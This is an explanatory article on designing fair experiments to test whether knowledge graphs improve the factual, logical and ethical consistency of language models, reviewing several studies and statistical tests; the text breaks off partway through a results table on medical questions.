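# Evaluating the Factual, Logical and Ethical Consistency of Knowledge-Grounded Language Models

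## Comparing a language model with and without a knowledge graph

A knowledge-grounded language model answers with the help of an external, structured store of facts or norms. This store is usually a knowledge graph, a set of statements that each link two things by a named relation. A language model on its own answers from its training, in which it learned to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. It sometimes produces fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Developers add knowledge graphs largely in the hope of reducing hallucinations, and *Can Knowledge Graphs Reduce Hallucinations in LLMs?* (Agrawal, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) surveys these efforts. Some researchers now supply norms in the same way, hoping for better moral verdicts.

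To test whether a knowledge graph helps, an experimenter asks the same model the same questions with and without the graph. A *grounded model* is a language model that receives material from an external store when it answers. An *ungrounded model* is the same language model answering from its training alone. An *arm* is one condition in the experiment, such as "no graph" or "shuffled graph".

An experiment that only compares a model with and without a knowledge graph is easy to run, but its results are hard to interpret because the two conditions differ in several ways. The grounded model receives more text, the text is in an unusual format, and it mentions relevant names, quite possibly including the answer. Any of these differences could raise its score.

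### Graphs of facts and graphs of norms

The phrase "knowledge graph" goes back at least to 1972, but its current use stems from Google's announcement of its own graph in 2012. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that the definition is still contentious and broadly defines a knowledge graph as a graph of data meant to convey knowledge of the real world, in which nodes represent things and edges represent relations between them. An edge and its two nodes form a *triple*, a statement with a subject, a relation and an object. Here are two small graphs, one of facts and one of norms.

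| Graph | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Santiago | capital of | Chile |
| Facts | Arica | located in | Chile |
| Facts | Lima | capital of | Peru |
| Norms | moving abroad for work | is a | major decision |
| Norms | major decision | calls for | consulting your partner |
| Norms | escaping violence at home | overrides | consulting your partner |

"Chile" is a single node no matter how many triples mention it, so a program can follow a chain of triples, called a path, from Arica to Chile to Santiago. The program can then answer the question "What is the capital of the country where Arica lies?" even though no single triple is enough to answer it.

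An *ontology* is the set of classes and relations that a knowledge graph may use, with the rules that govern them. If the ontology for the factual graph contains the rule that all capitals are cities, software can derive that Santiago is a city without anyone having entered that fact. In rough terms, *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) describes the ontology as a kind of schema, often a small part of the whole, and the graph as mostly data about individual things, possibly a huge number of them.

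Ontologies record conventions, which people can disagree about. Hogan and colleagues imagine one ontology in which an event has exactly one venue, so the Olympics don't count as an event, and another in which they do, and neither is the correct one. Such disagreements matter more in the norm graph, because somebody has to decide what counts as a "major decision" before the graph is useful.

The triple about major decisions amounts to a *rule of thumb*, a norm stated in one sentence, here "you should consult your partner about major decisions". Rules of thumb could be stored as a plain list, but a graph can also record which norm takes priority when two conflict, using a relation such as "overrides". *IREA* (2026), which proposes a method for retrieving norms relevant to a moral problem, notes that the method may fail to capture conflicts and priorities among norms.

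A triple can be correctly formatted and still be false. The World Wide Web Consortium maintains the most common format for triples, the Resource Description Framework (RDF). According to its *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), an asserted triple is a claim that something holds, and a graph is the conjunction of its claims. A graph is inconsistent only if no possible state of the world would make it true. So a graph with the triple (Arica, capital of, Chile) in place of the one about Santiago would be well formed and consistent but false. RDF 1.2 also allows a graph to record a statement without asserting it, for instance that Bob claims Alice's surname is Liddell. This could be useful for norms, because a graph's builder can record that a community holds a norm without asserting that the norm is right.

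Before scoring, an experimenter also has to decide how to treat triples that are missing from the graph, such as any about Bolivia in the factual graph above. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the graph doesn't contain or imply is false, while under the open-world assumption it is unknown. "I can't tell from this" is therefore a good answer under the open-world assumption but a wrong one under the closed-world assumption.

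*Unifying Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of knowledge graph: encyclopedic graphs such as Wikidata, commonsense graphs such as ConceptNet (which hold triples like "car, used for, drive"), graphs for a single field such as medicine, and graphs that include images or sound. Norm graphs are most similar to commonsense graphs because they mostly contain things people usually leave unsaid.

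### Ways to ground a model

The simplest way to give a language model access to a knowledge graph is to put triples from the graph in the prompt. Software matches the names in the question to nodes in the graph, collects the triples around those nodes and places a selection of them before the question, since a large graph holds millions of triples. Some systems rewrite the triples as sentences first. *LLM Inference Enhanced by External Knowledge* (2025) classes such methods as "loose coupling", because the graph and the model are used one after the other. In more elaborate versions, the model explores the graph over several rounds and chooses which relation to follow from each node.

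The model can also write a query in a formal language for a database to run. For RDF graphs that language is SPARQL, and a query for the capital of Chile looks roughly like `SELECT ?city WHERE { ?city :capitalOf :Chile }`. The database returns only exact matches, so it returns nothing if the graph instead names the relation `hasCapital` and points it from the country to the city. Writing the query therefore requires knowing the schema, and *Accurate SPARQL generation via in-context learning and schema-based query construction* describes how much effort that takes with the diverse schemas of biological databases.

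A third option is to train the model on the graph, for example by turning triples into sentences and training the model further on them. If the model then receives no triples when it answers, it is by the definition above an ungrounded model with a different training history. This complicates the experiment because the two arms no longer use the same model, and the experimenter can't swap one triple for another between questions. Training also requires access to the model's weights, which the developers of closed models don't release. *A Survey of Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Customized Large Language Models* (2025) makes this last point specifically about joint training.

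Finally, one can restrict the model's output to what the graph allows. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, set that probability to zero for any token that would lead off the graph. Their software starts from the things the question mentions, collects every path up to a fixed number of steps long, writes each path out as text and stores the results in a prefix tree, a structure that makes it quick to check whether some text is the beginning of a stored entry. While the model is writing a path, the weight of a path $w$ given the question $q$ is

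$$\prod_i P(w_i \mid q, w_1 \ldots w_{i-1}) \; C(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

where $P$ is the model's ordinary probability for the next token, and $C$ is 1 if the tokens so far, including $w_i$, begin at least one stored path and 0 if they don't. After "Santiago, capital of" the only continuation left in the small factual graph is "Chile". When the path is complete the restriction ends and the model writes its answer freely. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) switches the restriction on and off within the reasoning: the model writes ordinary text until it begins a triple, has to finish a triple that exists in the graph, and then writes ordinary text again.

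This guarantees only that every path the model writes exists in the graph, which is how Luo and colleagues define "zero hallucination". The path may still be irrelevant to the question, the graph may be wrong, and nothing restricts the answer that follows the path. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accordingly distinguishes restrictions on what a model may write from queries that another program executes, and both from checks on whether the output is correct.

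These methods also differ in how much control the language model has over the final answer. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) sorts medical systems by how far the structured component can overrule the language model. In the strictest systems, a separate program checks each answer against rules and makes the model try again if the answer breaks one. With retrieval, the language model determines the final answer and may ignore every retrieved triple.

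Even so, most experiments put triples in the prompt. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) attributes the shift toward this method to most leading models being closed. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that supplying a graph as text requires no change to the model and typically no training. However, each node or edge may take up a whole sentence, so the prompt can hold only a small part of the graph. The method also suits experiments because everything the graph contributes is in the prompt, where it is easy to remove, reword or falsify.

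### Four things to measure

*Factual accuracy* is the share of answers that match the facts. The experimenter measures it by comparing each answer with a *reference answer*, which the test counts as correct. Errors in the reference answers therefore make the score less reliable.

*Logical consistency* is the share of related answers that can all be true together. Finding a contradiction requires asking more than one question. For example, if one answer is that Santiago is the capital of Chile, a second question could be whether Santiago is a city. Linking the two answers often requires a rule from the ontology, such as "every capital is a city".

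*Ethical consistency* is the extent to which a model gives the same verdict on cases with no morally relevant differences. The *flip rate*, a narrower version that is easier to count, is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when only the wording or presentation changes. Both require a decision about which differences are morally relevant, but neither requires a reference answer, which is a large part of their appeal in ethics, where people often can't agree on one.

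*Adherence* is how closely an answer follows the supplied material, whether or not that material is right. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, their review of systems used in health care. They count comparing an answer with the retrieved evidence as a test of grounding, but not comparing it only with an outside reference standard.

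An answer can have any one of these properties without the other three. Suppose the experimenter supplies the false triple (Arica, capital of, Chile) and asks, "Ana has a job offer in the capital of Chile. Which city is that, and may she accept without consulting her husband?" A follow-up question asks whether Ana's job is in Santiago. The experimenter then repeats the original question about Tom, who has the same offer, with "wife" in place of "husband". The table gives four invented sets of replies, with accuracy and adherence judged by the city named for Ana's job.

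| The only property present | City named | Is the job in Santiago? | May Ana accept alone? | May Tom accept alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Santiago | No | No | Yes |
| Logical consistency | Valparaíso | No | No | Yes |
| Ethical consistency | Valparaíso | Yes | No | No |
| Adherence | Arica | Yes | No | Yes |

The properties aren't fully independent. True statements can't contradict one another, so a model that got every question in a group right would also be logically consistent. The contradiction in the factual accuracy row is possible only because the follow-up answer is wrong. A model can still be logically consistent without being accurate, for example if its answers about Chile are wrong but agree with each other.

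Ethical consistency is even easier to achieve. A model that always gave the same verdict, whether "yes" or "no", would score perfectly but miss cases where the verdict ought to change. If Tom were moving abroad to escape violence at home, the norm graph above would give a reason to treat him differently from Ana, and a different verdict would no longer be an inconsistency.

Adherence to the supplied material coincides with accuracy when that material is correct and sufficient. An experiment that supplies only true triples therefore can't show whether a model got its answer from the graph or from its training.

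### The arms of a fair comparison

Each additional arm keeps part of what the graph arm contains and removes another part. The table shows how these arms might look for the question about the capital of the country where Arica lies.

| Arm | What accompanies the question |
|---|---|
| No graph | Nothing |
| Graph | (Arica, located in, Chile); (Santiago, capital of, Chile) |
| Same content as plain text | "Arica is a city in Chile. The capital of Chile is Santiago." |
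| Irrelevant material of equal length | (Graz, located in, Austria); (Vienna, capital of, Austria) |
| Altered graph | (Arica, located in, Chile); (Lima, capital of, Chile) |
| Lookup with no language model | A program follows "located in", then "capital of", and prints the result |

Comparing a language model with and without a knowledge graph measures the total effect of everything the experimenter added, but it doesn't identify which of those additions caused the effect. The total may be all that matters to someone deciding whether to install such a system.

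The plain-text arm tests whether the graph's structure helps. If the model does equally well with the two sentences, it needed the information but not the graph format. The content of the two arms has to match closely. If the graph arm uses hand-checked triples and the text arm uses whatever a search engine returned, a gap between them could come from the facts rather than the format. Structure can help at two stages. It may help software find the right material, by following edges from Arica to Chile to Santiago, or it may help the model read the material once found. Giving both arms identical facts tests only the reading stage. To test the finding stage, the experimenter has to let each arm retrieve its own material from sources with the same content.

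An arm with irrelevant triples of equal length controls for the effect of adding text. A longer prompt can change a model's answers even when the added text is useless, and so can an instruction to consult the facts provided. Agrawal and colleagues assert that adding random information doesn't improve a model's reasoning. They're probably right, but this arm lets an experimenter check. The no-graph arm is still needed because irrelevant triples may distract the model and lower its score. The model could then score higher with the graph than with irrelevant triples, yet no higher than with no added material.

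Shuffled and altered graphs test whether the model uses the graph's content. To shuffle a graph, an experimenter randomly reassigns subjects, relations or objects among its triples. This keeps the names and format but breaks most of the facts. If accuracy stays as high as with the real graph, the model may have relied on hints, such as the presence of the word "Santiago" in the prompt. A shuffle can leave a correct answer intact by chance, which is worth checking. To alter a graph, the experimenter changes a chosen fact so that a model that follows the graph will give a particular wrong answer, in this case Lima. Accuracy should fall if the model relies on the graph, and the number to report is adherence, the share of answers that match the altered fact.

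A low number would be ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the graph, or it may have read the triple about Lima and rejected it, which most people would count in its favour. Invented places avoid this ambiguity, as the model has no prior knowledge that could conflict with the triple. This approach is harder to apply to norms. An experimenter can easily reverse "calls for consulting your partner", but if a model resists the reversed norm, the verdict alone won't show whether it did so out of habit or for good moral reasons.

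People are most likely to forget the lookup arm, in which a short program answers from the graph without the language model. If the test questions were generated from the graph, this program may answer nearly all of them, in which case the language model adds little beyond phrasing. The program should start from the same question in ordinary language, because translating the question into a query is much of the job. In a test of norms, the program might find the rule of thumb that shares the most words with the case and return the verdict attached to it. The language model's improvement over that result is a rough measure of how well it judges whether a norm applies.

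Everything else has to stay the same across arms, including the model and its version, the questions, the instructions apart from the supplied material, and the number of attempts. The number of attempts is easy to overlook when the grounded model explores a graph over ten rounds and the ungrounded one gets a single try. Comparing arms from different published papers rarely works because these conditions differ. Wang and colleagues note that studies on supplying graphs to language models vary in base model, tasks, scoring and amount of training, among other things, and they regard the lack of standard large-scale comparisons as a major gap.

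### Is a difference between two arms real?

Suppose an experimenter puts 200 questions to a grounded and an ungrounded model, with these results. The numbers are invented.

| | Ungrounded model right | Ungrounded model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded model right** | 150 | 14 |
| **Grounded model wrong** | 10 | 26 |

The grounded model answers 164 questions correctly (82%), and the ungrounded model answers 160 (80%). It is fair to say that the graph raised accuracy by two percentage points.

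All of that gap comes from the 24 questions that only one model answered correctly. The grounded model got 14 of them right, and the other model got 10. Both models were right on 150 of the remaining 176 questions and wrong on 26, so removing all 176 would leave the four-question lead unchanged. Those questions show how hard the test was and affect the size of the lead as a percentage, but they contain no information about which model is better.

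The exact sign test uses only the questions on which the models differ. Suppose the graph made no difference to the chance of a right answer. Then each of the 24 questions would be as likely to favour the ungrounded model as the grounded one, like the toss of a fair coin. The test asks how often 24 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 10, in either direction:

$$p = 2 \times \sum_{k=14}^{24} \binom{24}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{24} \approx 0.54$$

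We would expect to see a lead of this size more than half the time even if the graph had no effect.

The same two scores can reflect stronger or weaker evidence of a difference between the models. If the grounded model had won 4 questions and lost none, the scores could still be 82% and 80%, but *p* would be 0.125. With 30 wins and 26 losses, it would be about 0.69. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the percentages alone, so the count of questions won and lost is worth looking for. With 24 differing questions, the split would have to reach 18 to 6, a lead of six percentage points, to pass the conventional threshold of 0.05 (*p* would be about 0.02, compared with about 0.06 for 17 to 7).

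A *p* of 0.54 doesn't show that the graph is useless either. The 95% confidence interval for the grounded model's share of the questions that only one model answered correctly runs from roughly 37% to 78%. With 24 such questions out of 200, the graph's effect could be anything from a loss of about three percentage points to a gain of nearly seven. The experiment was too small to tell whether the graph helps, and adding easy questions that both models answer correctly wouldn't change that.

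The test treats the questions as independent, but they aren't if twenty of them depend on the same triple. Consistency measures should therefore count each group of related questions, or each pair of matched cases, as one unit. The comparison can also be affected by chance in the models themselves. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an ungrounded model run twice on the same questions will answer some of them differently. Running each arm several times shows how many of the 24 disagreements would have occurred without the graph.

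## Tests on public questions with real graphs

Most experiments with grounded models use questions about public facts. The graph is either an existing one, such as Wikidata, or one built by software that extracts triples from Wikipedia or other documents. The other conditions in the experiment determine how much can be learned from comparing results with and without the graph.

*From Hallucinations to Facts* (Joshi, Sengupta and Ekbal, 2024) built a graph about environmental sustainability from Wikipedia. Three people rated the factual consistency of answers from 1 to 5 before and after triples were added. ChatGPT's score rose from 3.2 to 4.8, and that of the much older GPT-2 rose from 1.9 to 4.2. The experiment had no arm with the same facts as plain text, with irrelevant or shuffled triples, or with lookup alone. Omitting the lookup arm is the worst flaw, because the raters judged consistency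 with an original text and the triples came from such texts, so a program that simply printed the triples would probably have scored well.

In one example from Joshi and colleagues, a user asks whether bioenergy is really a significant part of the future energy mix. ChatGPT alone puts bioenergy at 10% of the world's current energy supply, which they mark as wrong. The grounded answer gives a projection of 13.1% for 2030, which doesn't correct the claim about current supply. Their automated fact check compared a grounded Llama 3 (0.87) with an ungrounded ChatGPT (0.81), so grounding was not the only difference between them.

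### OKGQA: counting false claims in long answers

*Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better experiment. Its benchmark, OKGQA, asks for a paragraph, which contains many claims to check. Most earlier tests ask for a single name or date, and a wrong answer doesn't show whether the software retrieved the wrong triple or the model made something up.

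A language model wrote the questions by filling templates such as "Why did [person] take [action] at [time]?" with entries from DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. Some questions require a description or an explanation ("Why did Nixon choose to resign from the presidency in 1974?"), and others require a comparison, an evaluation or a prediction. A language model and three human raters then scored the questions for qualities such as naturalness and relevance, and the team revised the instructions over four rounds to bring the two sets of scores closer together. The team produced 850 questions this way and later expanded the set to 2,050.

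Each question comes with its own piece of DBpedia. Software collects every triple within two steps of the entities the question mentions, about 8,200 triples on average. It then simulates a random walk that keeps jumping back to those entities, and drops the nodes the walk rarely reaches, which leaves about 150 triples.

The experiment compares three ways of choosing from what remains. In each, software ranks nodes and edges by how similar they are to the question and gives points to the top *k*, from *k* points down to 1. *Triple* retrieval takes the separate triples with the most points. *Path* retrieval starts from high-scoring nodes and extends chains from them. *Subgraph* retrieval looks for one connected piece of the graph. Paths and subgraphs both aim for a high value of

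$$S = \sum_{v} p_v + \sum_{e} (p_e - c_e)$$

where $p_v$ and $p_e$ are the points of the nodes and edges included, and $c_e$ is a cost for each edge that keeps the selection small.

To count false claims, Sui and colleagues used two existing methods. FActScore splits an answer into single claims and checks each against Wikipedia. SAFE does the same with Google searches. Both report the percentage of claims that the source supports, and GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge for both. These are the main results:

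| Arm | GPT-4o, FActScore | GPT-4o, SAFE | GPT-4o-mini, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added material | 55.3 | 82.5 | 50.2 |
| Wikipedia passages | 69.5 | 87.4 | 65.7 |
| Triples | 72.5 | 89.2 | 67.7 |
| Paths | 75.6 | 90.2 | 70.5 |
| Subgraph | 75.3 | 90.8 | 70.1 |

The graph raised GPT-4o's FActScore by 17 to 20 points, and three smaller open models gained about as much. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step without added material didn't help (54.3). The judge also rated the grounded answers more comprehensive (77% with subgraphs, up from 65%), so they didn't score better merely by leaving things out.

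However, plain Wikipedia passages account for 14 of the 20 points, so most of the benefit came from having relevant information at all. The remaining three to six points may not be due to graph structure either, because the text system had to find its own passages in Wikipedia, while the graph systems chose from a small neighbourhood that the experimenters had prepared around the right names.

The results also depend on the checker. DBpedia comes from Wikipedia, and FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia, so a model that only repeats DBpedia triples will usually be scored as accurate. With SAFE, which searches more widely, the gain is only seven or eight points. The baselines differ too, with 45% of the ungrounded GPT-4o's claims unsupported under FActScore but only 18% under SAFE. The differences between arms are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

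### What happened when the graph was wrong

Sui and colleagues also damaged the graph on purpose. They deleted edges, swapped the relations of two triples, pointed edges at the wrong object, or replaced a relation with the most plausible wrong one. They varied the share of edges affected.

Accuracy fell as more edges were damaged. Once about half were damaged, models given triples or paths were less accurate than a model reasoning step by step with no graph. Plausible wrong relations did more harm, and with them the graph helped only until about 40% of the edges were damaged. Subgraphs held up best, perhaps because a connected piece contains more undamaged triples relevant to the same question.

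The decline is good evidence that the models used the content of the triples, since most of the damage left the names and the format in place. The thresholds are less reassuring than they look. Sui and colleagues are surely right that a graph like Wikidata is unlikely to be half wrong, but a user with one question cares whether the triple about that question is wrong. The ungrounded model is also a weak baseline. The Wikipedia passages scored 14 points higher than it did, so the damaged graph would have lost its lead over them much sooner. Because the experiment measured accuracy and not adherence, the results don't show how often a model repeated a false triple.

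### Does structure add anything to plain text?

*Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) compares text and graph retrieval using the same 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles on Latin American culture. One arm retrieved passages from the articles, and the others retrieved triples that a language model had extracted from the same articles. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered one four-option question per article.

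| Arm | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No added material | 60.2% |
| Passages of text | 93.4% |
| Separate triples, as text | 75.6% |
| Connected subgraph, as text | 73.1% |
| Subgraph with a trained graph encoder | 89.7% |
| Subgraph with a trained encoder that ignores connections | 89.5% |

Text scored clearly higher than triples, probably because extraction loses information. When Poulenard and colleagues gave the extraction software hints about the topics of the questions, the graph scores rose by about two points. In the last two rows, an encoder, which is a small network, turns the retrieved subgraph into numbers that go straight into the language model. Training an encoder raised accuracy by over 16 points, but one that just averages the nodes did as well as one that follows the edges. The gain came from training on similar questions, and the shape of the graph contributed almost nothing.

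These questions suit text because a single article contains the answer to each. *When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers harder tasks for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means putting retrieved material in a prompt. It compares ordinary text retrieval with seven systems that build a graph from documents, in this case old novels and medical guidelines, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. On simple factual questions about the novels, text retrieval scored 60.9% and the best graph system 60.1%. On questions that require connecting several facts, text retrieval scored 42.9% and the best graph system 53.4%.

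But comparing the best of seven graph systems with a single text-retrieval system favors the graphs. On the medical questions that require connecting facts, three of the seven beat text retrieval and four did worse. The benchmark also favors graphs because Xiang and colleagues generated its questions from networks of entities and relations that they had extracted from the documents. The experiment didn't test the model without retrieval, so it can't show how much either method adds to the model's performance without it. The graph system with the shortest prompts used about 1,000 tokens, close to text retrieval's 900, but several others used many times more.

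*Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026) summarises several other comparisons in which graphs also improved answers to questions that require combining facts but worsened answers to simple lookup questions.

A third comparison suggests that the benefit depends on the model and the prompt. Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, used RGB, a public benchmark that supplies documents with each question. They turned the documents into a graph with GraphRAG, a Microsoft system that extracts entities and relations and then summarises clusters of them. On questions that require combining documents, the best graph version raised GPT-3.5 from 55% to 87%, but GPT-4o-mini only from 82% to 88%. The graph versions also had new prompts. When GPT-4o-mini received the graph with a lightly adapted version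 of RGB's own prompt, it scored 80%, slightly below its 82% with plain text. Judging by the percentages, there were about a hundred questions, so the small differences for GPT-4o-mini mean little.

The difference on false documents is far too large to be chance. GPT-4o-mini answered 96% of these questions correctly with no documents. Given documents containing false answers, it still got 71% right from plain text, but at best 35% from a graph of the same documents. Extraction may strip away the surrounding detail that makes an error look suspicious, leaving false statements in the same form as true ones. When the prompt told the model to rely only on the external material, accuracy was zero. The pattern isn't general, since GPT-3.5 got only 9% right from text and 24% from the best graph version.

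### Shape and wording

A triple could be useful because of its place in the graph or just because of its words. *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization* (Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness, 2026) compared methods that rely on each, using FactKG, a public set of 108,675 claims labeled by whether DBpedia supports or refutes them. Every method received the triples one step away from the entities a claim mentions.

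| Method | Accuracy | On negated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using 29 hand-made features | 66.54% | 41% |
| Graph neural networks | about 70% | about 50% |
| BERT reading the triples as text | 92.68% | 92% |

Most of the 29 features describe the graph's shape or the types of relation it contains, such as how many separate pieces it has or whether it has any relations about places. A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node, computed from the node's name, and repeatedly updates it using the node's neighbours. BERT, a small language model from 2018, took the claim followed by all the triples as input, joined into one text.

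BERT, given the graph flattened into a string, outperformed the graph network by more than 20 points. For claims like these, most of the useful information is evidently in the words of the triples and how they match the words of the claim. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that BERT can compare each word of the claim with each word of the evidence, while a graph network first compresses the words into summaries. A graph network also encodes which edges exist but has trouble with missing ones, which would explain why it performed at about chance on negation. Flattening seems to lose little, which is encouraging for the usual practice of pasting triples into a prompt.

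The graph was still useful, because the software found the triples by following its edges. BERT may not have got all of its accuracy from those triples, though. About half the test inputs exceeded BERT's limit of 512 tokens and were cut off, yet accuracy stayed above 92%. The remaining triples may have been enough, or BERT may have learned from the 86,367 training claims what true claims tend to sound like. The comparison didn't include a version of BERT that read only the claims, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

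Upadhyay and colleagues also gave 300 of the claims to two more capable models, with and without the triples. With the triples, GPT-4o-mini rose from 72% to 84% and GPT-4.1-mini from 75% to 84%. GPT-4o-mini got 63 claims right only with the triples and 25 only without them; for GPT-4.1-mini, the counts they report were 49 and 21. A sign test on these counts gives *p* of about 0.001 or less for each model, so neither difference is plausibly due to chance.

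Much of the gain comes from claims that something exists, where GPT-4o-mini gained 24 correct answers with the graph and lost none. One claimed that the artist Keith Haring had a predecessor. Without the graph, the model took this to be about artistic influence and called it true. The reference answer is "refuted" because DBpedia has no "predecessor" triple for Haring. The test relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the graph as false, and the model had no way to know this without the graph. Some of the improvement therefore reflects access to the test's conventions rather than better knowledge of the world.

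### Failures of retrieval and failures of reasoning

On claims that require several steps, GPT-4.1-mini gained nine correct answers with the triples and lost nine, so they gave no net benefit. Either the one-step neighbourhood lacked the necessary triples or the model failed to connect them, and we can't tell which from FactKG.

Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, built a benchmark from Wikidata. They gave GPT-4.1 random pieces of the graph, and it wrote questions about them, along with the exact triples needed for each answer and a SPARQL query. Software ran the query to confirm the answer. The benchmark records the necessary triples so that an experimenter can check whether the retrieval software found them before judging whether the model used them well.

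GPT-4o-mini failed on only 8 of 1,630 candidate questions when given exactly the right triples. Finding those triples was much harder than answering from them. The next table shows how GPT-5-mini performed with different retrieval methods. An answer counts as correct if it contains at least one right name.

| Retrieval method | Needed triples found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31% |
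| Plan-on-Graph (model explores step by step) | 36% | 42% |
| Reasoning on Graphs (trained to predict paths) | 55% | 67% |
| SubgraphRAG (trained to score all nearby triples) | 79% | 78% |

SubgraphRAG outperformed the other methods even though it returned about 200 triples per question and the average question needed only three. A missing triple harms a capable model's answers more than many unnecessary ones do. Smaller models stopped benefiting from longer lists sooner. Questions that start from three or more entities were the hardest for every method, because most methods search from each entity separately and miss where the searches should meet.

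There are two reasons not to conclude that reasoning is solved here. First, the questions were easy to match to their triples because they were written from them. Cattaneo and colleagues also removed the eight questions that GPT-4o-mini failed to answer from the right triples, though removing so few hardly matters. Second, reading three correct triples is easier than picking those three out of 200, so some errors in the table may still be reading errors.

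*Ontology-Guided Neuro-Symbolic Inference* (Labre, 2026) also found harm from irrelevant material, in this case definitions rather than facts. The definitions came from OpenMath, an ontology of mathematical symbols. Its entry for the greatest common divisor, for instance, includes the rule that gcd(*a*, *b*) = gcd(*b*, *a*). Labre gave three small models 500 competition-style problems with and without retrieved definitions, and a separate model scored each definition's relevance. Only 24% of problems had a clearly relevant definition, and 66% had nothing close. Many of that 66% were word problems about ages or earnings, for which OpenMath has no vocabulary.

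Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, did better with the definitions at every level of relevance. The general-purpose Gemma 2 9B did slightly worse with loosely relevant definitions and better with relevant ones. Labre concludes that relevant definitions help and irrelevant ones hurt, which is plausible but only partly supported. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, did worse with definitions when it had one attempt per problem, and its losses grew as the definitions became more relevant. A stricter relevance threshold also changes which problems remain in the test, and the test never supplied deliberately irrelevant definitions for the same problems.

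Some of the samples are also very small. The most striking gain, 33 points in geometry, comes from the strictest relevance level. Only 6 of the 41 geometry problems pass even a looser level, so the gain amounts to one or two problems.

### Answers that don't need the graph

The model may have learned public facts in training, which makes these experiments hard to interpret. Cattaneo and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini on Mintaka, an older public set of questions written by people. With no graph, it got 79% right, compared with 31% on their new questions. With SubgraphRAG, the Mintaka score rose to 86%. This seven-point gain could mean that the graph helps little, or that the model had already learned most of what the graph could provide. The same uncertainty applies to the clinical study in the next section that found no gain on public medical questions. Cattaneo and colleagues add that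 recent models have probably been trained on the older benchmarks, and they cite an estimate that only 30 to 60% of the questions in several popular ones are factually correct.

A weaker model leaves more room for improvement, and Poulenard and colleagues deliberately chose one. But the result may not hold for stronger models, and the RGB results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini show how much can change between two models.

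A right answer from a grounded model is also weak evidence that it used the graph properly. One question from Cattaneo and colleagues is about the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. The correct route goes from Gregory to his child, to his grandchild, and then to "saint". Gregory is also a saint, so a system that ignores his family and gives his own status is still marked correct. In multiple-choice tests like that of Poulenard and colleagues, a triple can help merely by ruling out the wrong options.

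Citations don't establish whether a model relied on the graph, because a model that already knows the answer can find a suitable triple to cite afterwards. In the FactKG experiment, GPT-4.1-mini cited triples in all 300 of its grounded answers, about six per answer, but the prompt had told it to. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that a citation doesn't prove that the cited triple supports the verdict. Altering the graph tests more directly whether the model relies on it.

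## Tests with invented, altered and shuffled facts

A model can't have already learned a newly invented fact, so if it answers questions about an invented drug correctly far more often than chance, it must have used the supplied material. Altering a real fact makes the supplied material contradict what the model has probably learned.

In *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) introduced Fakepedia, an early dataset of altered facts. They started from triples that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly and replaced the object of each. A language model then wrote a paragraph to fit each false triple, such as one that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Each question offered two options, the true answer and the false one given in the text.

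When told to rely only on the text, Mistral 7B chose the text's answer 92% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 28%. Without that instruction, the figures were 90% and 1%. These models are long out of date, but the results still show how hard adherence is to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo's 1% may reflect good judgement rather than poor reading, because a model that hasn't been told to trust the text can reasonably answer "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, even if the text says otherwise.

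### Real and invented medical facts

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, tested the same software on real and invented medical facts. Both are affiliated with Samyama.ai, which makes the graph engine they used, so they have an interest in the outcome. Their real graph was PrimeKG, a public graph of drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes. The study has more arms than most, although no single test used them all:

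| Arm | What accompanies the question |
|---|---|
| No graph | Nothing |
| Simple retrieval | Triples one step away from nodes that resemble the question |
| Written queries | The results of graph queries written by a separate model |
| Plain text | The passage that contains the fact |
| Extraction | A fact that a model took from the passage and stored in the graph |
| Lookup with no language model | A program queries the graph and picks the matching option |

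In the written-queries arm, GPT-4.1 wrote the queries for every answering model and had up to two rounds to correct them. Differences between the answering models therefore don't reflect how well each one writes queries.

The real questions came from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The invented questions had four options each and were about fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

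| Model | MedQA, no graph | MedQA, simple retrieval | MedQA, written queries | Invented, no graph | Invented, written queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 23.3 | 98.7 |
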